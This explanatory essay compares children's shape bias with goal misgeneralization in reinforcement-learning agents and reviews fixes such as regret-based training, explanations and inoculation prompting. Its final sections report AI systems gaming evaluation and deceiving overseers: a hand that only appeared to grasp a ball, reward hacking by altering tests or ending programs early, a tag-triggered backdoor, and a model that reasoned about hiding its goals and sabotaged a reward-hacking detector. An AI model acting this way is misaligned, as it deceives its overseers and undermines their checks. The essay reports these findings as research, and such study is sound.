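Brown and Young's agents seem to have carried over knowledge of particular features. An agent trained on a red cross will also go to a blue cross, because the cross shape has value wherever it appears. But valuing crosses does not give the agent a reason to treat shape as the important feature of its next goal.

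In the model, training changes the latent values but never the salience matrix. Suppose an agent has learned to seek a red cross and a blue plus, and then trains on a green circle. If features do not affect each other, the model divides the new value between green and circle exactly as it would for an untrained agent. A rule that "goals go with shape" would give any new shape a larger share, which would require a change in the salience matrix.

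The model's good fit suggests that stored values are enough to explain most of what these agents did. But the agents had little opportunity to learn a rule, since none had more than two goals.

Faster learning is not evidence that a learner has acquired a rule. The toddlers' rule about shape may have helped them learn names more quickly at home. Some maze agents also adapted to a second goal without any drop in performance, but a stored value for a feature that both goals shared is enough to explain this.

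Simple associative learning can produce something closer to a rule if the training is varied enough. Smith and colleagues describe a neural network that learned from the features of 300 noun categories that two-year-olds commonly know. The network learned which kind of feature matters in which circumstances and applied this to unfamiliar things, giving more weight to shape if they were solid and to material if they were not.

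Earlier learning can also make a new feature stand out, which psychologists call highlighting. This is the opposite of the effect Brown and Young found. Smith and colleagues give the example of adults who first learn that a red square belongs to category X and then that a red circle belongs to category Y. They learn to associate Y with the circle and pay little attention to its colour.

The maze agents had much the same sequence of features, such as a red cross followed by a red plus, but they valued the new feature less than they would have without the earlier training. Both of an agent's goals led to the same reward, so red already predicted it and the agent had less to learn about the plus. The outcome changed for the adults. Red predicted category X, which was now wrong, so they turned to the feature that could explain the new category.

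A new word is usually a new outcome, so highlighting may be the better comparison for children who already know some names. In an experiment reported in *Highlighting* (Yoshida and Burling, 2012), two-year-olds saw objects with an unusual texture, such as a rough red elephant. The experimenter said either "elephant, *vap*" or "elephant, red, *vap*". Children were more likely to take "vap" as a word for the texture when they heard both familiar words, and they did so more often than chance only in that condition. The familiar words apparently accounted for the shape and colour, leaving texture for the new word.

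The evidence that children learn this way in general is mixed. In a picture task, three- and four-year-olds showed highlighting mainly on one of the two tests that reveal it in adults, and five-year-olds showed it only on the other. In another study, only a third of eight- and nine-year-olds showed the expected effect.

### Why these agents favoured shape and earlier ones favoured colour

Brown and Young attribute their agents' general preference for shape to their convolutional networks, citing the shape bias that Ritter's and Feinman's studies found in image classifiers. The architecture is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Hill and colleagues' agents also had convolutional networks but favoured colour when they had to learn equal numbers of shape and colour words. The classifiers in Ritter's study had been trained on photographs whose labels depended heavily on shape, whereas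 Brown and Young's agents started from random parameters.

The pictures the agents received are a more likely cause. In the maze where Langosco and colleagues found a preference for yellow gems, the goal was often tiny. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that in the largest mazes, a line or gem covered only one to four coloured pixels when it was visible at all, too few to show much of a shape. In Brown and Young's mazes, every object filled a square of 16 by 16 pixels, and each shape always looked the same.

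Hill's agents had a harder task. The objects in their room rotated, and the agents approached them from different directions, so a single shape could produce many different images. The colours also varied slightly, but an agent could still identify a colour from a small part of the image.

The choice of colours also affects the results. Much of the earlier maze agents' apparent preference for colour depended on which colour channel they used to find a yellow goal. Brown and Young's red and blue goals each occupied only one channel, which removes that ambiguity. Their black goals matched the walls, which lowered the average influence of colour.

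"Shape" and "colour" are therefore too broad to describe what these agents prefer. In the fitted model, the four training shapes average 6.2 in strength and the three training colours average 3.6. Without the cross, the strongest feature, and black, the weakest, the averages are 5.3 and 4.7. If Brown and Young had used only red and blue diamonds, they would probably have reported a preference for colour.

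No study has put the same agents in all these environments, so the contribution of each difference is unknown. But children's preferences also change with how noticeable a colour is. Smith and colleagues describe a 1992 experiment in which children heard either "This is a riff", which suggests a name for the object, or "This is a riff one", which suggests a word for one of its properties. When the object was a dull olive green, children applied both kinds of word to other objects of the same shape. When it was glittery, they still applied the name by shape but applied the property word by colour. When the experimenters shone a spotlight on the glitter, children often applied even the name by colour.

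## Ways to steer an agent toward the intended feature

A designer who wants an agent to seek lines rather than yellow things can add training situations in which only lines earn a reward. If such situations are hard to produce, the designer can use words during training to indicate which feature matters, or try to give the agent a more human sense of which things are alike. These last two methods leave the rewards ambiguous but try to change how the agent generalizes from them.

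### Moving the coin

Langosco and colleagues tested how many training levels need to separate the coin from the end of the level to stop their coin-game agent from running past the coin. They trained several agents, varying the share of levels in which the coin lay in a random spot instead of at the right-hand end. Moving the coin in just 2 per cent of levels, about 2,000 of the 100,000 used in training, made agents much more likely to go for it, and larger shares helped further.

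When the coin has been moved, going to the coin and going right earn different rewards, so even an agent that starts with a strong preference for going right gets evidence against that preference.

Counting collected coins can make an agent look better than it is, because one that simply runs right will hit some coins by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained only with coins at the end got the coin in 59 per cent of test levels. An agent that moved right and jumped at random came within four percentage points of that. Langosco and colleagues allowed for accidental hits by calculating how often an agent would hit a coin it could not see.

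*CoinRun* also describes an agent that kept learning in levels with moved coins, without any reward information there, and reports that it generalized correctly. Unrewarded levels can reveal that two goals no longer call for the same behavior, but they cannot by themselves show which goal the designer intended, so the agent still needs some other reason to choose the coin.

Training does not always have to cover every position. Shah and colleagues scattered coins over the last 20 per cent of each level, and the agent then went for coins anywhere in the level. The cheese maze needed more variety. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the top right corner and made the region larger for each new agent. Agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large, even though location had become an unreliable guide. The amount of variety that works in one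 task therefore does not reliably predict how much another task needs.

The yellow-line agent could similarly be trained in mazes that contain both a red line and a yellow gem, with a reward only for reaching the line. Mazes with only a red line would be less useful, because an agent that looks for brightness in the red channel could find both red and yellow lines without learning anything about shape.

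### Training on the levels with the most regret

Situations that separate two goals may be rare, and a designer may not know which ones they are. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, proposed finding them through regret, which measures how far an agent falls short of the best it could have done:

regret in a level = best possible average reward − the agent's average reward

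Suppose a mouse gets a reward of 1 for reaching a piece of cheese, and the cheese is in the top left corner in 999 of every 1,000 mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner averages 0.999, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average, which is 1, could produce this mouse. But its regret, the best possible score minus its own, is 1 in the rare mazes and 0 in all the others. If a second program, called the adversary, picks the mazes with the highest regret, it will pick only the rare ones. The mouse will then average 0 until it learns to look for the cheese.

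Standard training aims to maximize average reward over a fixed mix of levels, whereas minimax regret training aims to minimize the agent's regret on whatever mix the adversary finds worst. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved a theorem about each method. Both theorems allow for imperfect training, which may stop anywhere within a small distance ε of the best score.

The first theorem concerns standard training, with rewards scaled so that no level is worth more than 1. If the share of separating levels is no larger than ε, some policy counts as good enough in training but perfectly pursues the wrong goal after deployment. The corner-seeking mouse is an example, since its shortfall of 0.001 is less than 0.01. The theorem shows that training could end with such a policy, but not how likely this is, which depends on the agent's inductive biases.

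According to the second theorem, an agent within ε of the minimax optimum will also be within ε of the best possible average reward after deployment, whatever mix of levels it meets. This is because an agent that can see the whole level could in principle earn the maximum reward in every one, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. An agent within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε in every level, and therefore in any mixture of levels. The guarantee covers only levels that the adversary could have chosen.

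The researchers then tested whether existing methods come close to this ideal. In one task the cheese was usually in the corner, and in another it was usually on a dish. In the third, the mouse collected keys to open chests. Only the chests earned a reward, but in most training levels keys were so scarce that collecting them all was worthwhile. The share of levels in which the intended and unintended goals called for different behavior ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10.

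With standard training, the mouse pursued the wrong goal unless levels that separated it from the intended goal made up about 10 per cent of training in the corner and key tasks, or 1 per cent in the dish task. The regret-based methods store the levels where the agent seems to fall furthest short of the best possible performance and train on them repeatedly. In the corner task, all of these methods produced agents that sought the cheese when 1 per cent of levels separated the goals, and some of the methods did so with an even smaller percentage.

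These methods also failed in some conditions. An adversary that can only replay levels fails if no separating level ever comes up. A more flexible adversary, which edits stored levels to make new ones, succeeded even when the original mix had no separating levels, but only if its edits could move the cheese out of the corner.

A second difficulty is that the best possible reward in a level is usually unknown. The practical version of the method estimated it using the highest reward the agent had obtained there. In the key task, agents rarely did well by chance in separating levels, so the method underestimated how much reward they were missing, and the flexible adversary did worse than standard training. When the researchers supplied the true best reward, calculated separately for each maze, the same adversary worked in all three tasks at every nonzero share of separating levels.

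The method has a considerable advantage over adding particular levels by hand because the designer does not have to guess which wrong goal the agent might learn. However, the reward must be correct in the rare levels, and the designer may not have thought about those cases.

### Explanations that mention one feature

In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021) left the rewards ambiguous and used words to indicate which feature mattered. Their agent entered a room with four objects and earned a reward for choosing the odd one out. During training, the correct object was unique in colour, shape and texture at once. In the test, one object was unique in colour, another in shape and a third in texture, so the agent's choice showed which feature it followed.

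Some agents trained with explanations that mentioned only one feature, such as shape. A program generated a description of an object when the agent faced it and, after the agent chose, a reason why the choice was right or wrong. The agent's network had to predict the words of these explanations as well as choose actions, and the training algorithm adjusted its parameters to improve both. The agent did not receive the explanations as instructions, and the test included no explanations.

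Agents trained without explanations tended to follow colour. Those trained with explanations followed the feature that the explanations mentioned, whether colour, shape or texture, more than 85 per cent of the time. The rewards were the same in every group, so the explanations caused the difference. Each group had only three training runs, but the effect was large and in the intended direction for all three features.

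Lampinen and colleagues suggest that predicting the words influences the agent's internal representations. An agent that has to predict sentences about unique shapes must extract shape from the image, and its policy can then use that information. In the terms used for the maze agents, the explanations may have made shape more salient without changing how well shape predicted reward.

Further experiments tested which properties of the explanations mattered, using tasks in which only one feature identified the odd one out. Sentences unrelated to the objects in the room gave no benefit. Sentences about the objects helped much less when they did not depend on the agent's behaviour. Giving the agent explanations as input, without requiring it to predict them, did not help, perhaps because a network can easily ignore an input.

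The agents could also learn to find out for themselves which feature mattered. In another task, they had three trials in which they could change an object's colour, shape or texture, then choose an object and see whether it earned a reward. A fourth trial, with a reward ten times as large, required them to apply what they had found. Only agents trained with explanations learned to do this. The skill would be useful for an agent facing an ambiguous goal, provided that it can experiment safely and its rewards show which feature is intended.

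The main objection to training with explanations is that someone has to know the relevant feature and explain it many times. Lampinen and colleagues could use a program to generate the explanations because they had designed the task. They note that a person can learn from a single explanation, whereas their agents had to learn the language and the task together through many repetitions.

### Instructions that account for unwanted behaviour

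Words can also stop a learner from generalizing a feature. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Inoculation Prompting* by further training language models on small sets of answers to maths questions, written in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained on these answers then answered other questions in Spanish and capitals too.

The researchers then added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example and left the answers unchanged. When they removed the instruction after training, the model answered in English, but still often in capitals. Their explanation is that the instruction had already made Spanish answers likely, so training did little to change the model's general tendency to use Spanish. The instruction had not made capitals more likely, so the model learned to use them by default.

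This resembles blocking, since the learner changes less when something else already accounts for the outcome.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, applied the method to a proxy feature, which accompanies the right answer in training but may not do so later. They trained a model to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In training, reviews that mentioned ambiance always scored 3 or 4, and all others scored 2 or less. The test reversed this pattern, so a model that relied on ambiance would do badly.

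Some models were trained with an added instruction, such as "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews." When tested without that instruction, they scored reviews much more accurately than models trained in the ordinary way. The best wording recovered most of the accuracy lost to the misleading pattern. Instructions about an irrelevant feature, such as shoe size, worked much less well, so the instruction had to describe the actual pattern to work well.

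The designer therefore has to know about the proxy feature in advance. The wording can also matter in ways that are hard to foresee. In another experiment, Wichers and colleagues tried to stop a model from agreeing with users' wrong answers. The training instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective.

A more serious objection is that the unwanted behaviour may remain and reappear when a cue triggers it. When Wichers and colleagues again told the review model to use ambiance, it relied more on the misleading pattern. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied models trained on harmful examples such as insecure computer code, which can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. Adding an instruction during training prevented this on standard tests, but the bad behaviour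 returned when a test included an instruction similar in form to the training one, even if it had the opposite meaning. The effect was weaker but still present when the models trained on answers they had produced themselves or on examples that included reasoning.

*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that a behaviour is most likely to return when a prompt puts the model in an internal state close to the one it was in during training. Similarity of internal state predicted the behaviour's return better than similarity of wording did. The evidence is a correlation from two behaviours in one family of models, so it does not establish that the internal state causes the return.

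Adding good examples can leave a similar gap. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 per cent of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model learned a rule that depended on the subject. It gave no harmful answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were harmful.

The agents trained with some moved coins might likewise have learned to seek coins only in certain kinds of level. Langosco and colleagues' test could not rule this out, because it used levels like the ones they had added to training. Shah and colleagues' result is more reassuring, because their test put coins in parts of the level where the agent had never seen one.

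### How similar this is to naming for children

In all these experiments, words changed what learners took from the same examples. The 17-month-olds who heard names for zups and daxes played with the same toys as the no-name group, but only they extended new names by shape. Nobody told them that shape mattered, so they had to discover what two things with the same name had in common. Lampinen and colleagues' explanations identified the relevant feature outright, which is closer to telling a child, "It's a zup because of its shape."

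Inoculation prompting is more like the experiment with the rough red elephant, where familiar words described the shape and colour, leaving texture as the meaning of the new word "vap". Similarly, the instruction about Spanish explained why the examples were in Spanish, leaving the capitals for the model to learn.

Both effects depend on words the learner already understands. Tan and colleagues found that a meaningless string of characters did not work as an instruction. They then gave two names a meaning by training a model to answer in Spanish when told "You are Bob" and in capitals when told "You are Alice". In later training, "You are Bob" prevented the spread of Spanish about as well as an explicit instruction did. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect on capitals, and the researchers could not explain why.

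O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, did this on a much larger scale with an invented word. They trained a model on documents that used the word to name a special mode in which AI systems give harmful answers for research purposes but behave normally otherwise. They then trained it on risky medical, financial and sports advice while telling it that it was in this mode. When tested without the word, the model gave risky advice 21 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for a model that was trained with the same instruction but had never learned what the word meant.

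The model also kept harmless features of the training examples, such as answering in German. But an instruction in plain English reduced the risky advice further, and the method did not work reliably in a smaller and a larger model of the same family. Prompts similar to the training prompts still brought back some of the bad behaviour.

Like "dax," an invented word starts without a meaning, but the resemblance to the toddlers' learning is limited. The toddlers learned something about names in general and applied it to words they had never heard. None of these experiments tested whether a model that had learned several invented words would treat the next one in the same way. Lampinen and colleagues also did not test whether agents that had followed shape with the help of explanations would prefer shape in a new task with different objects and no explanations. That would be the closest test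 of whether an agent can acquire something like a shape bias from words.

### Making representations more like people's

A designer could also try to change which things an agent treats as alike before training it on a particular goal. One method would be to show people three objects, ask which is the odd one out, and adjust a network until it rates the other two as most similar. If people pick a yellow gem as the odd one out from a yellow line and a red line, the network would learn to treat the two lines as most similar. An agent built on this network might then more easily learn a goal defined by shape rather than color.

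In *Using natural language and program abstractions to instill human inductive biases*, Kumar, Correa and colleagues (2022) tested a related idea with people's descriptions of patterns. They first had to find out which patterns people expect. Each participant saw a grid of 16 red or white squares with one covered, and guessed the covered square's colour, assuming that a very simple rule had produced the grid. The next person saw the result with a different square covered. After many steps, the grids reflected what people consider simple, such as lines and recognizable shapes. For comparison, a neural network produced other grids that were statistically similar.

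The researchers then trained agents to uncover the red squares in a hidden grid while uncovering as few white ones as possible. People did better on grids that came from people than on the network's grids, but an ordinary agent did better on the network's, even though it had trained only on people's. The agent had evidently learned different regularities from the ones people use.

During training, other agents also had to predict a numerical summary of a written description of the hidden grid. When people had written the descriptions, the agents did better on people's grids than on the network's, as people do. When the descriptions listed the row and column of every red square, the agents did not do better on people's grids, although the lists contained all the information needed to draw the grid. People's descriptions were shorter and used ideas such as "U shape". Agents that learned from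 computer programs with similar reusable ideas also became more like people, which suggests that the ideas mattered more than the language.

This is good evidence that an agent can acquire a human preference for certain patterns without anyone specifying them. But all the agents had the same goal, to uncover red squares. The experiment changed how well they predicted where the squares would be, and did not test which of two goals an agent would pursue.

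Perceiving things as people do may not be enough to make an agent pursue what people intend. The image classifier AlexNet contained plenty of information about shape but based its answers mostly on texture. Likewise, an agent could represent two lines as similar and still go to the yellow gem if training had tied reward to colour.

Designers would also have to decide whose judgments to use and which question to ask. Tsimane' children gave shape no special weight in the novel noun task. American children choose by shape much more often when they hear a name than when someone asks which objects go together. A network trained on one set of judgments could therefore acquire a preference that other people, or the same people answering a different question, do not have.

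### Building a preference in or teaching it

A built-in preference exists before training and a taught one comes from training, but the difference is less clear in practice. The range of words that Hill's agents learned and the blurred, faint pictures in Lu's visual diet both created preferences through training. An engineer who used either of the resulting networks for a new task, however, would start with a preference already in place.

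A network that favours shape will apply that preference to every ambiguous goal, including ones the designer has not anticipated. This helps when the intended goal is a shape but hurts when it is a colour. Kumar and colleagues found a similar disadvantage in their task, where human descriptions made agents better at people's grids but worse at the network's. Adding mazes with red lines corrects one goal more directly, but the agent may face the same ambiguity again when its next goal is a green circle.

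The methods also differ in what the designer must know. The designer needs to know the right feature to use explanations and the wrong feature to use inoculation prompting. Regret-based training requires neither, but its reward must be correct in unusual situations. Matching human judgments requires only that people's sense of what is alike suits the task, which may be hard to check when the task is unfamiliar.

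### What raising children has to do with it

AI safety researchers have argued on online forums about whether raising children is a good model for training AI agents. One side points out that parents do not need a perfect reward system. They often encourage behaviour in a child that they would not want an adult to take to extremes, and most children turn out well anyway. On this view, parents succeed because they understand children's inductive biases and know which early influences will last, so AI designers should study how training forms goals instead of only looking for the right reward.

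Critics reply that parents understand very little about their children's inductive biases. They think most values pass from parents to children without any plan, because children inherit their parents' genes, grow up in similar surroundings and imitate adults who are not trying to teach them anything. Deliberate effort does have some effect, and one critic guessed that it could raise the share of children who love playing the piano from about 3 per cent to 35 per cent.

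Defenders answer that the relevant understanding is practical. For example, a parent who sees a boy scowl as he agrees to clean his room can predict that he will stop cleaning it once the rewards stop. They add that designers control how reward affects an AI system, so they can choose much of what genes determine in a child. Both sides relied on examples and guesses, and a defender conceded that deliberate parenting is probably not the main influence on children.

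Research on the shape bias gives each side some support. Most children acquire the bias without anyone intending to teach it or needing to understand it, because the nouns they hear happen to name things of similar shapes. But researchers who understood how the bias forms used seven weeks of play to help children acquire it earlier, and others used nearly the same procedure to teach infants to attend to function. These studies show that knowing how a learner generalizes can make deliberate training effective, at least for the meaning of words, but they are much weaker evidence about values.

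Another objection is that children and AI systems may not share the biases that human values depend on. Any learner that generalizes well from real-world data must favour simple explanations, whatever it values, so people and neural networks probably both do. Even if people and AI systems shared 99 per cent of their inductive biases, those might be only the ones every such learner needs, and human values could depend on the remaining 1 per cent.

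The experiments on colour and shape support part of this argument. When every feature predicted the label equally well, networks relied on colour, which is simpler to describe in pixels than shape is. Young children extend an object's name to others of the same shape, although they too can see colour at a glance. A preference for simple rules doesn't determine which of the two features a learner will use, because what counts as simple depends on how the learner perceives the world and what it has already learned.

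## How a preference for the right kind of feature can still fail

Suppose a designer gives an agent a preference for shape, so that it goes to the red line and ignores the yellow gem. The agent may still disappoint the designer, because people seldom care about shape for its own sake. They want a cup to hold water, and shape is only a proxy for that, since a cup-shaped object with a hole in the bottom won't hold water.

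### When shape stands in for function

Gentner (1978), in *A Study of Early Word Meaning Using Artificial Objects*, tested whether children name things by their form or by what they do, using two toys she built. The "jiggy" was a box with an orange face whose eyes and nose moved when a child worked a lever. The "zimbo" was a converted gumball machine that dropped jellybeans when a child worked a similar lever. Once the children knew both names, she showed them a hybrid that looked almost exactly like the jiggy but dropped jellybeans, and asked what it was.

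Children aged two and a half to five mostly called it a jiggy, although they were very interested in the jellybeans. They asked for the zimbo repeatedly and learned its name faster, so they had practised the word "zimbo" more. Gentner concluded that an object's function influences which names children learn first, while its form largely determines which other objects they think a name applies to.

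Older children named the hybrid by its function, but the oldest participants, like the youngest, named it by form. The experiment had only 57 participants, aged from two and a half to adulthood, and many adults answered "jiggy-zimbo" until Gentner asked them to pick one name. It is therefore good evidence about young children but does not show that adults put function first.

*Naming in young children* (Smith, Jones and Landau, 1996), which introduced the phrase "dumb attentional mechanism", provides better evidence of a difference between children and adults. The objects had a large base with smaller parts attached, such as a piece of cork board with coloured gears. In some experiments, participants saw a demonstration of a function that required only the base or only the parts. Adults took the function into account when deciding which other objects had the same name, but three-year-olds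 didn't.

The three-year-olds had understood the demonstrations, because seeing them changed which objects the children judged to be alike. The demonstrations did not change how the children used names, but making the base larger, and so more salient, did. A learner can therefore have the relevant knowledge and apply it in one task but not another. A designer who finds that an agent can predict what a tool does still needs to check whether the agent uses that knowledge when choosing a tool.

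Children can put function ahead of shape at the same age if they get the right information. Diesendruck and colleagues showed three-year-olds sets of three objects. The children still extended the name by shape when told what the named object could do, but extended it by function when told what all three objects were meant to do. *Young Children's Use Of Functional Information To Categorize Artifacts* (2000) reports that four-year-olds named by function more often when the function plausibly explained how the object was built, and when they took longer to answer. Shape may be a quick first answer that children can correct. Researchers disagree about when function becomes central to children's understanding of names. According to Truxaw (2006), some put it as late as about six, while others think children are sensitive to function much earlier.

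A second example can also steer a learner away from the proxy. *How children generalize novel nouns* (Stansbury, Witt and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which four-year-olds learned an invented name for a familiar object. Most children who saw one example chose something that looked like it, while those who saw two chose something of the same kind much more often. In their own experiment, Stansbury and colleagues tracked the eye movements of children aged five to eight who heard the same name for two objects, such as a bracelet and a watch. How much children compared the items early in a trial predicted whether they then chose another thing of the same kind, such as a pendant. A second example may therefore not help a learner that doesn't compare it with the first.

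### A rule learned from rigid things

The shape bias can also fail because a child applies it to unsuitable things. Shape is a good guide to what a hammer or key does, but what a sponge or towel can do depends mainly on its material. Samuelson and Smith (2000), in *Children's attention to rigid and deformable shape in naming and non-naming tasks*, found that three-year-olds know this. The children chose objects made of the same material when asked which ones shared a property with a soft object, such as being squashable enough to fit in a cup. But when asked which ones shared its name, they chose by shape, even if they had just watched someone squash it.

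Samuelson and Smith suspected that the children were overgeneralizing from the nouns they knew. Most early nouns name categories of rigid things that are alike in shape. The few names for soft things that children learn early, such as "towel" and "napkin", can follow "a" and have plurals, like the names of rigid things.

There were two other possible explanations. Any request for a name might draw children's attention away from what an object can do, whatever their age. In that case, two-year-olds should choose by shape at least as often as three-year-olds. Or children might have learned to associate the phrase "This is a ..." with shape, in which case the effect should keep growing as they hear the phrase more often. Only the overgeneralization account predicted a peak at three, when children know many names for rigid things but few other names.

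Samuelson, Horst and colleagues (2008), in *Rigid thinking about deformables*, tested these predictions with 16 children at each age from two to four. The experimenter named an object, showed what it could do, and then asked, one at a time, whether six other objects had the same name. All three age groups could extend the names of rigid objects by shape. For soft objects, only the three-year-olds favoured shape over material. Two-year-olds accepted shape matches and material matches about equally often, as did four-year-olds who had seen the object squashed or folded. Another group of three-year-olds still chose by shape when they heard "some" instead of "a" before the name.

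The result is consistent with children applying a rule too broadly, then narrowing it as they learn more kinds of names. But the researchers compared different children at each age and did not measure which nouns they knew, so the link to vocabulary is an inference. The main analysis excluded twenty other two-year-olds, mostly because they did not finish, skipped questions or did not seem to understand the task. The researchers found the same pattern when they relaxed some of these criteria. It is also debatable whether the three-year-olds were wrong. A bean bag has a usual shape, and an invented word could refer to things of that shape. The children's choices were mistaken only in comparison with how adults say most soft things are categorized.

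An agent that had learned "goals go with shape" from many rigid objects could make the same kind of mistake. Asked to fetch a sponge, it might bring a block of wood cut to the same shape. Training it on more rigid objects would strengthen the rule and make this error more likely. Testing it early in training could miss the problem, just as testing only two-year-olds would have missed it in children.

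### Shape bias and damaged photographs

Engineers have often wanted networks to have a shape bias because they expected it to improve robustness, or accuracy on pictures that differ from the training set. Geirhos and colleagues found that training a network on repainted photographs made it favour shape and also made it better at recognizing noisy or distorted pictures. They attributed the better recognition to the shape bias.

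Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, separated the two. They trained copies of a small ResNet on 20 ImageNet categories, using different kinds of picture to encourage a shape bias. One kind was an edge map, a line drawing that a computer makes from a photograph by keeping the outlines and removing the texture. Every network also trained on ordinary photographs and reached about 87 per cent accuracy on them. The researchers then measured accuracy under 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur and frost. The table also shows how many of 100 cue-conflict pictures each network classified by shape and how many by texture.

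| Special training pictures | By shape | By texture | Accuracy on corrupted photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 64.7% |
| Repainted photographs | 34 | 2 | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 62.0% |
| Repainted edge maps | 55 | 6 | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then repainted photographs | 62 | 5 | 71.6% |
| Repainted edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 79.0% |

The network trained on edge maps chose by shape four times as often as the ordinary one but was slightly worse at recognizing corrupted photographs. The most robust network chose by shape only 22 times. Mummadi and colleagues concluded that training on natural pictures in many styles makes a network robust, and that the shape bias is a by-product of that training.

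Part of this argument depends on how one measures the bias. By the usual score, which counts only answers that match shape or texture, the network trained on repainted photographs gets 34/36, or 0.94, and the one trained on edge maps gets 46/61, or 0.75. This reverses their ranking, because the score leaves out the 64 pictures for which the first network gave neither answer. A second test supports the original ranking. When the researchers cut photographs into 16 squares and shuffled them, which destroys the overall shape, the edge-map network recognized 28 per cent and the other 36 per cent. Even by the usual score, the link between shape bias and robustness does not hold, since the most robust network scores only 0.63.

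The cue-conflict pictures can also give misleading scores. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) shows examples in which the supposed texture contains recognizable outlines of the second object, so a "texture" answer may be based on shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that clearing the background of the test pictures, as Tartaglini and colleagues did, raised ordinary networks' scores about as much as training on repainted pictures did. A designer who used the score to check whether training had worked could mistake the effect of changing the test pictures for an effect of training.

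Later surveys of many networks also find no general benefit. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) compared 48 versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in their training. Networks with a stronger shape bias were less accurate on ordinary photographs. Some of the networks had trained on adversarial pictures, which are altered slightly to fool a classifier. Among those networks, the ones that relied about equally on shape and texture coped best with such attacks and with sketches and cartoons. Among the rest, networks with a stronger shape bias were better at recognizing sketches and cartoons but were not more robust in general. *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (2024) found that networks with a stronger shape bias usually coped better with changes of style but worse with noise.

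The visual diet modelled on human development seems to be an exception. Lu and colleagues found that networks trained on it were about twice as accurate as ordinary ones under heavy noise, blur and bad weather. Under one strong adversarial attack, accuracy rose from 11 to 39 per cent. But the diet consisted of blurred and faint pictures, so the networks had practised on degraded images as well as acquiring a shape bias. Maturing contrast sensitivity, the part of the diet that increased shape bias most, also increased robustness most. This fits the idea that the same change in training produced both improvements, but it does not show whether either caused the other.

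Mummadi and colleagues also found that ordinary networks already contain features that hold up when pictures are corrupted, but make little use of them. When the researchers adjusted only the parameters that rescale activity between layers, using pictures corrupted in the same way as the test pictures, accuracy under one type of noise rose from 61 to 83 per cent. The network already had most of the ability it needed, but its preference for weaker features hid this, much as the three-year-olds' way of naming hid what they knew about sponges.

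### A hand that only seemed to grasp

A well-known case from 2017 shows how an agent can learn to look successful without succeeding. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano and colleagues trained agents without writing a reward function. People watched pairs of short video clips and picked the better clip in each pair. A second network learned to predict their choices, and its predictions served as the agent's reward.

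OpenAI's description of the work mentions a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. The hand learned to move between the camera and the ball, so it looked to the people watching as if it was holding the ball. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made it easier to judge depth.

A preference for shape would not have helped here, because from that camera a hand around the ball and a hand in front of it had nearly the same outline. Unlike in the yellow-line maze, the fault was partly goal misspecification, because people approved of clips in which the hand held nothing. The fix therefore changed what the evaluators could see and left the agent's inductive biases alone.

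### What plays the part of shape for a language model

A language-model agent writes text, runs programs and uses other software. Its designers want it to be honest and to do what users ask, but no single visible property shows whether it meets these goals. In training, a true answer is often also a confident one that evaluators like, and a working program usually passes its tests. An agent could therefore learn to pursue confidence, evaluators' approval or passing tests instead. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent earns reward through such a feature without doing the task, for example by altering the tests so that a broken program passes.

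Training examples for a language model also leave open how broadly it should generalise from them. An answer containing unsafe computer code is an example of code, of carelessness and of harm to the person who asked. A model trained on such answers might learn only to write unsafe code, or it might change its behaviour on every subject.

Jan Betley and colleagues tested this in a study that *Nature* published in January 2026. They further trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with a program and the assistant supplied code with an undisclosed security flaw. On eight open-ended questions unrelated to programming, the model then gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, for instance by saying that AI should rule over people or by recommending something dangerous. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. In some models, up to half of the answers were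 misaligned. Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment.

Two comparison groups show that the learned behaviour depended on what the code meant in its context, much as naming changed what toddlers learned from the same toys. A model trained on secure code did not become misaligned, and neither did a model trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a computer security class. The assistant's output in the security-class examples was the same as in the original ones, but the assistant was doing what the user wanted instead of deceiving them.

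In another version, the training examples contained flawed code only when a particular tag appeared in the user's message. The resulting model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions when the tag was present, but rarely otherwise. Anyone who tested it without the tag would have thought it harmless.

### When cheating on tests spreads

Betley's training examples were deliberately harmful. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) asked whether something similar could happen by accident in reinforcement learning. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, either in extra training documents or in its instructions. They then trained it on tasks that Anthropic had used to develop its models, choosing ones that allowed cheating. One trick was to end the program early so that the grading software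 counted it as a success.

The model learned to cheat, as the researchers had expected. At about the same point in training, it began to do worse on tests of misalignment unrelated to passing programming tasks. It showed two behaviours that nobody had rewarded. When asked simple questions about its goals, it reasoned about hiding them in about half of its responses, and when asked to help write software for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time.

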